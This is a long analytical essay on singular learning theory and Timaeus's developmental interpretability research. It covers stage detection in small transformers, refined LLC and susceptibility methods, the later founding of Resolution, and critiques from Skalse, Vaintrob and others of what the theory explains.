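The simple theory does not predict these stages. In its transitions, loss falls while complexity rises, and the standard theory of deep linear networks likewise has them learning increasingly complex functions. In LM3, LR3 and LR4, both λ and the loss fell. When both fall, the later solution has the lower free energy at every n, apart from the constants, so the posterior would favor it from the start rather than switch to it as n grows. Either the constants matter a great deal, or the estimates of λ are misleading away from a minimum, or SGD reaches these solutions late for reasons unrelated to a Bayesian transition. Hoogland and colleagues call a full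 theoretical account an open problem.

### Trajectory PCA

The 2024 version had a second method for finding stages, trajectory PCA, which it also calls essential dynamics. This method follows the network's outputs, while the LLC describes the loss landscape around the network's parameters.

1. Choose a fixed set of inputs.
2. At each checkpoint, record all the model's outputs on them as one long list of numbers.
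3. Use principal component analysis to find the few directions in which these lists vary most over training.
4. Plot the path of the model along those directions and look for sharp turns, or for places where it curves as if in orbit around a fixed point.

Three directions captured about 78 per cent of the variation in both models. Turns in a plot of these directions can be meaningless, because a random walk produces similar curves. Hoogland and colleagues therefore counted a turn only if it appeared at the same time in every two-dimensional view and pointed to the same place, which they called a form.

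The language model had forms at about steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the ends of stages LM2 and LM4, but none at the other two boundaries. The match was looser in the regression model. Its first form came at step 2,500, which was 1,500 steps after a boundary, and its last came at about step 169,000, in the middle of LR4. The language model's two forms seemed to have a meaning. One corresponded to the end of a word, where the next token should start with a space, and the other to the induction pattern.

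On this basis, Timaeus claimed in its progress report that trajectory PCA "can be used to discover emergent behaviors in small language models". It considered this, combined with the LLC, some evidence that developmental interpretability could lead to automatic methods for eliciting a model's capabilities, so that researchers would not have to test for each one by hand. Two interpretable forms in one small model are weak evidence for that. The 2025 versions of the paper drop trajectory PCA and forms and identify stages from the LLC alone, so the finding appears only in the first version. The companion post had already said that the study of forms needed many more sanity checks.

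### From "phase transition" to "developmental stage"

A commenter on Timaeus's launch announcement asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur in networks larger than toy models. The commenter pointed out that many papers use the term for any S-shaped loss curve, and that such a curve can have other causes. For instance, several parts of a network may be useful only in combination, so progress is slow until all have begun to form. The commenter wanted people to specify whether they meant the shape of the curve or something more precise.

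One of the toy-model researchers replied by distinguishing Bayesian from dynamical transitions. A Bayesian transition is a phase transition in the sense of statistical physics. "Dynamical transition" has no agreed definition in deep learning, and the researcher used it for training that stays near one critical point and then near another. The researcher conceded that nobody had yet established Bayesian phase transitions in networks beyond toy models, but was reasonably confident that they exist.

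The transformer results made the term "phase transition" harder to keep. The toy model's loss has clear plateaus at known critical points, but the language model's loss has none, and its gradients never come close to vanishing. The stages can also be slow, which was the reason Timaeus gave for replacing the term with "developmental stage," borrowed from biology. The LR4 stage, for example, takes up 194,000 of the regression model's 500,000 steps.

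The new term, "stage", is more accurate and also commits its users to less. A stage is whatever lies between two plateaus of the LLC, so almost any uneven curve will have stages. This makes the claim that training "divides into stages" partly true by definition. The substantive finding is that the boundaries line up with changes in what the network does. The stages also don't confirm the conjecture from *Towards Developmental Interpretability* that the transitions seen in training are phase transitions in the sense of SLT, because nobody sampled the posterior of either transformer to check.

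### Correlation and cause

The paper's titles show a similar retreat. In February 2024 it was called *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. A workshop version by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues later that year was called *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*. The February 2025 title made the strongest claim, that degeneracy "drives" development. The version published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in August 2025 replaced "drives" with "and".

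The last title fits the evidence best. Even in the version with "drives" in its title, Hoogland and colleagues wrote that future work should seek a causal connection between changes in degeneracy and changes in structure. In 2024 they also conjectured that development would stay simple at the large scale even in much larger models, but the 2025 version presents the two transformers as case studies and doesn't claim that other networks develop in the same way.

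They observed that the estimated LLC and the network's structure change at about the same times. This would happen if degeneracy determined which structures SGD can reach, as the theory suggests. But it would also happen if an induction circuit formed for unrelated reasons and altered the landscape around it, and so changed the LLC. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to alter the degeneracy directly and see whether the structure still formed at the same time.

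Timaeus's statement that changes in the LLC "predict" phase transitions should be read with the same care. In the toy model, Chen and colleagues used known values of λ to calculate a switch in the posterior, then found it where they expected. In the transformers, Hoogland and colleagues identified the stage boundaries from a completed LLC curve, so the curve showed when something had changed but did not predict the change in advance.

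## The plans, the objections and what came of them

Timaeus's progress report ends with the group's plans. It saw its first four papers as groundwork and was impatient to apply them to alignment. It planned to spend most of its effort in 2024 on developmental interpretability. The existing tools could show when a circuit forms. Timaeus wanted new ones that could find where it forms, what it means and how it connects to other circuits, eventually without manual searching.

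It also announced two newer directions. Structural generalisation is the study of which internal structures are involved when a model's predictions change because its inputs have changed. Timaeus expected this to lead to tools for mechanistic anomaly detection, which is noticing when a model reaches its answer through an unusual internal process. The geometry of program synthesis is the study of training as a search for programs, including what kinds of program the search tends to find. Timaeus hoped to learn from it why a network might become goal-directed or seek power.

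Timaeus gave dates only for its plans in developmental interpretability. It expected to have some idea by mid-2024 of whether automated circuit discovery was feasible, and it aimed by the end of that year to analyse GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. It described the other two research directions as ambitious programmes that would take several years.

### Finding circuits

Timaeus seems to have missed both dates. Its review of 2024 lists the year's papers, and none is an analysis of GPT-2. The review instead reports that the techniques now ran on models with billions of parameters. It does not assess circuit discovery and says only that the group expected new techniques for it in 2025.

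The group did make progress on finding where structure forms. A paper it presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025 introduced refined versions of the LLC. The ordinary estimate lets every weight in the network vary, while the weight-refined version lets only one component vary, such as a single attention head. The data-refined version measures the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code. The researchers tracked these numbers for every head of a two-layer transformer during training. Heads that ended up with different functions, such as induction or matching brackets, developed along different curves, and some came to specialise in code. The researchers also used the curves to find a previously unidentified circuit that handles multigrams, which are common combinations of tokens that need not be adjacent.

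That is real progress from detecting when a model changes during training to locating where in the model the change happens, but the model was very small, and people still had to work out what each attention head did.

The group's next tool was the susceptibility, which measures how the sampled behaviour of one component responds when the data distribution shifts slightly towards one input. Repeating this for many inputs and components gives a table of responses, in which inputs that the model handles in similar ways should have similar rows. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) looks for clusters of such inputs in language models. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) runs the method backwards, starting from a desired change inside the model and calculating which change in the training data should produce it. Re-weighting the data in this way sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit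 in a small language model.

*Patterning* comes close to the causal experiment that the transformer study lacked. But it doesn't settle whether degeneracy drives development, because new data changes both the loss landscape and what is worth learning.

The best outside test so far is from November 2026. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested whether the geometry of the loss agrees with a circuit identified by other means. They used the billion-parameter Pythia model on the task of closing nested brackets correctly. They first found a five-stage circuit using only interventions, such as setting a component's output to zero and seeing how the predictions changed. Then they measured the local geometry of all 144 attention heads and MLPs (the layers between the attention layers) at 154 points in training.

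Changes in a component's geometry correlated with changes in its causal importance, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. This supports SLT less strongly because the figure comes from the Fisher trace, which adds up the ordinary curvature in all directions, and because the correlation was largely a trend shared by the whole model. A count of tightly constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to individual components. It tracked causal changes across components in general, but not the growth of circuit components that had already formed.

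Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the standard sampler at this scale. With the usual pull towards the trained weights, it moved each weight by several times the weight's own size, which changed the model's predictions. Making the pull strong enough to prevent this produced an estimate that reflected little except the prior. Estimates from large models may therefore describe a region well outside the solution they are supposed to measure.

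The question Timaeus hoped to answer by mid-2024 is still open. Its tools can pick out components and help researchers decide where to look, but nobody has yet used them to automatically recover a complete circuit in a large model.

### Changing the data

Structural generalisation changed the most of the three. By late 2024, in AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland was describing developmental interpretability as just one part of SLT for alignment. Susceptibilities come closest to continuing the old plan, since they measure how a model's internals respond to a shift in the data. But Timaeus has mostly used them to interpret models, and its review of 2024 reports no tool for anomaly detection.

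*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, the 2025 study of training data, returns to the developmental idea. Data attribution estimates how much one training example affects a model's performance on another example. Most methods give a single value for all of training. If networks learn in stages, this influence should change from stage to stage, peak sharply at the transitions, and sometimes change sign.

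The study first tested this in a toy model that learns a hierarchy of categories, for which the researchers could also derive the influences mathematically. A reversal might happen as the network moves from broad categories to narrower ones. While it is learning to tell animals from plants, an example about a robin helps it with salmon, because both are animals. Once it starts to separate birds from fish, the same example can hurt its performance on salmon. The predicted changes appeared in the toy model, and in language models the influence between tokens shifted at around the known developmental stages. An example that looks harmful at the end of training may therefore have been useful earlier, which matters to anyone who filters training data.

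### Turing machines and mazes

Work on program synthesis has produced theorems, though about very simple programs. Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues began most of the work for *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) at Timaeus. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a table of rules, each specifying what to do in a given state when reading a given symbol. Rules change in discrete steps, so there is no smooth landscape to study. The researchers create one by giving the machine a probability of misreading each rule, so that the loss varies smoothly with those probabilities.

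Their main experiment used 38,019 machines that all gave the right answers on the same test strings. The task was to accept strings that contain an A or a 0. The machines differed in how they used their two spare states. In some, accepted and rejected strings never passed through the same intermediate state, while in others they shared one. Although the machines gave the same answers, their tables of susceptibilities differ. Snikkers and colleagues proved that keeping the two paths separate forces certain blocks of the table to have rank at most two, meaning that every row in those blocks can be described using two patterns. They also proved that a symmetry in a machine's rules produces a symmetry in the table.

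This is good evidence for the programme's underlying claim that the loss landscape around a solution contains information about how the solution works. It is far from showing that the method could detect goal-directedness, because the machines are small enough to enumerate and the researchers knew the structure they were looking for.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (January 2026) comes closer to addressing goals. It studies reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the reward an agent earns and the best it could earn. It proves that the LLC plays the same role in a Bayesian posterior over policies as it does in ordinary learning. The theory predicts that agents progress from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

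The researchers trained agents in a small grid world and found that pattern, with regret falling in steps while the estimated LLC rose in steps. The LLC estimate also changed when they used only situations where the old and new policies earned the same reward. An agent can perform equally well on a test before and after learning a different rule, so a measure that detects the change would be valuable for safety. But the experiment shows such detection only for an agent in a maze, and with the kind of transition that the simple theory handles best.

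### From Timaeus to Resolution

In 2026 Murfet, Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, another founder of Timaeus, joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to start Resolution, a much larger nonprofit that launched under the name Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads the research. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to automate as much alignment research as possible. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts its base funding at $108 million, with another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Timaeus had about $2.5 million for all of 2025.

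SLT plays a smaller part in these plans than it did at Timaeus. It is one of several approaches, which include game theory and scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The founders write that SLT might show when to intervene in training to influence a model, but not how the model should behave. They say that any of their approaches could fail.

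### Skalse's polynomial

Readers debated almost none of this in the comments on the progress report. The few comments were congratulations, a wish for a reading list, a broken link and a moderator's note. At the end of 2025 the post became eligible for the LessWrong Review, in which users reassess older posts, but as of August 2026 nobody had left a review.

The substantive debate had taken place three months before the report, under a post that the report links. Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) argued that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise, that is, do well on data they haven't seen. A large network can represent a great many functions that fit its training data and fail on everything else, yet training usually finds one that works. As Skalse summarises it, SLT's answer is that solutions with a low learning coefficient dominate the posterior,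 that these are simple functions, and that simple functions generalise. Skalse denies that a low learning coefficient implies a simple function.

The counterexample is a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ1·x⁴ + θ2θ3·x³ + θ4θ5θ6·x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10·x + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15

Suppose the only data point is x = 1, y = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. Most people would guess the constant, f(x) = 1. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because it leaves the most parameters free to move. (The first version of the post had the coefficients in the opposite order, which made the constant the favourite, until a commenter noticed.)

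The functions x⁴ and the constant have the same learning coefficient, λ = 5/2. To represent x⁴, θ1 must equal 1 and each of the four products must equal zero. To represent the constant, the last product must equal 1 and the other four coefficients must be zero. Each function therefore requires five conditions, and each condition adds 1/2 to λ. The multiplicity m, however, is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. Multiplicity multiplies a region's share of the posterior by (log n)^(m−1), which favors x⁴ by a factor of (log n)⁴, or about 2,300 at n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

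So Skalse was right about which function wins, for a slightly different reason. A smaller model makes the same point without a tie:

f(x) = θ1·x⁴ + θ2²

At x⁴, θ2 is zero and the loss rises only as θ2⁴, so the learning coefficient λ is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. At the constant function, θ2 is 1 or −1 and λ = 1. The learning coefficient depends on how a model is built, and in some models the intuitively worse guess, here x⁴, has the lower value.

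Foré, in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, thought that this example undercut part of Skalse's argument. Skalse had written that SLT ignores the map from parameters to functions, but the example works because the learning coefficient depends on that map. Foré also pointed out that SLT does address generalisation, since it shows that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data approaches λ/n. That is true, but it doesn't explain why λ should be low for the problems people care about.

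Murfet's reply, in the discussion under Skalse's post, separated two questions. One is how it is possible at all for a model with too many parameters to generalise. Murfet thought SLT came close to answering this, apart from some gaps such as the difference between Bayesian learning and SGD. The other is why neural networks in particular do it, and here Murfet conceded that SLT was far from an answer. It could only reduce the problem, using a formula for the average error of settings drawn from the posterior:

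G(n) = L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

L₀ is roughly the loss of the best solution, and ν, the singular fluctuation, is a second quantity from Watanabe's theory. Someone would still have to explain why all three are low for neural networks on natural data.

Skalse answered that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet added that some people in the field had come to believe SLT explained more than it did, and that it was fair to criticize how its supporters presented it. For the moment, Murfet saw SLT's value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, and Skalse agreed that it would probably be useful there.

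Hoogland defended the link between λ and simplicity by calling the polynomial pathological. In neural networks, some parameter changes leave the function unchanged only at certain solutions. For example, a ReLU network with one input computes a function whose graph is made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces lie on the same line, the joint between them can slide without changing the function. Simpler functions have more of these hidden joints. Skalse accepted that λ probably does track simplicity in neural networks. The link is plausible, but it needs evidence from neural networks because Watanabe's theorems don't establish it.

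Skalse's own explanation is that simple functions take up far more of a network's parameter space than complex ones, so training is likely to find a simple one. A commenter objected that this doesn't single out neural networks either, since any simply described map from parameters to functions, even one that generalises badly, has some bias against complex functions.

### Finite data and approximate singularities

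Skalse also objected that SLT describes the limit of infinite data, where older theories already explain generalisation. Murfet replied that only experiments can show how useful the limit is, and that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at small sample sizes in the toy model of superposition.

Dmitry Vaintrob (2025) makes this point much more strongly in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The formula holds for a fixed model once the dataset size n is large enough, but in the worst case the required n grows exponentially with the number of parameters, far beyond the size of any real dataset.

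The theory also requires exact singularities. For example, the loss w1²·w2² has λ = 1/2. Adding a tiny quadratic term, 0.000001·(w1² + w2²), makes the loss curve upward in every direction, so the true λ becomes 1. But as the tolerance falls, the volume of good settings shrinks roughly as it did before until the tolerance reaches about 10⁻¹², which corresponds to a trillion data points. With any realistic amount of data, an estimate would come out near 1/2, which may well be more informative than the theorem's value of 1. Vaintrob thinks the theorem does not explain what researchers are measuring in real networks.

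Vaintrob gives two cases where the theory seems to fail even as an approximation. One is a network that learns modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face). A different theory, from physics, predicts this network's free energy well, and its main term comes from the way many neurons spread over a distribution of weights rather than from a single singular point. The other case is approximating a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. SLT works well if the matrix has a few strong directions and the rest have zero strength. In real networks the strengths fall off gradually, roughly as i^(−0.4) for the i-th direction. The hundredth direction is still 16 per cent as strong as the first, and the thousandth 6 per cent, so there is no natural cutoff.

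Vaintrob only sketches the mathematics for the second case. Vaintrob admires Timaeus's experiments but proposes calling them thermodynamic measurements and no longer treating them as confirmations of SLT. This seems fair for the transformer results, because an LLC curve can mark the stages of training whether or not its values are true learning coefficients. But it also means that the success of the measurements is weaker evidence for the theory than Timaeus suggested when it wrote that its papers had verified SLT's predictions.

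### What should be at the centre

Two commenters disagreed with the emphasis of Hoogland and colleagues' original agenda, in opposite directions. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, called it one of the most interesting agendas in the field but doubted that phase transitions should be its central object. Kosoy would focus on generalisation instead, because people need to know when a system that behaves well in training will continue to do so. For that, SLT would need an account of SGD, or some other practical algorithm, in place of ideal Bayesian learning. It would also need to explain what makes neural networks different from other singular models, the question Murfet had conceded to Skalse. Nobody replied to Kosoy. The recent work on SGD addresses the first need, but the explanation of what sets neural networks apart is still missing.

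John Wentworth, by contrast, wanted more emphasis on phase transitions, because extrapolation fails there. That comment drew no reply either, but another reader, Mikhail Samin, asked a related question about whether researchers could see a transition coming. Murfet answered that the learning coefficient seemed to change earlier than training or test performance, at least in the toy model, but didn't know whether it changed early enough for researchers to catch a structure as it starts to form.
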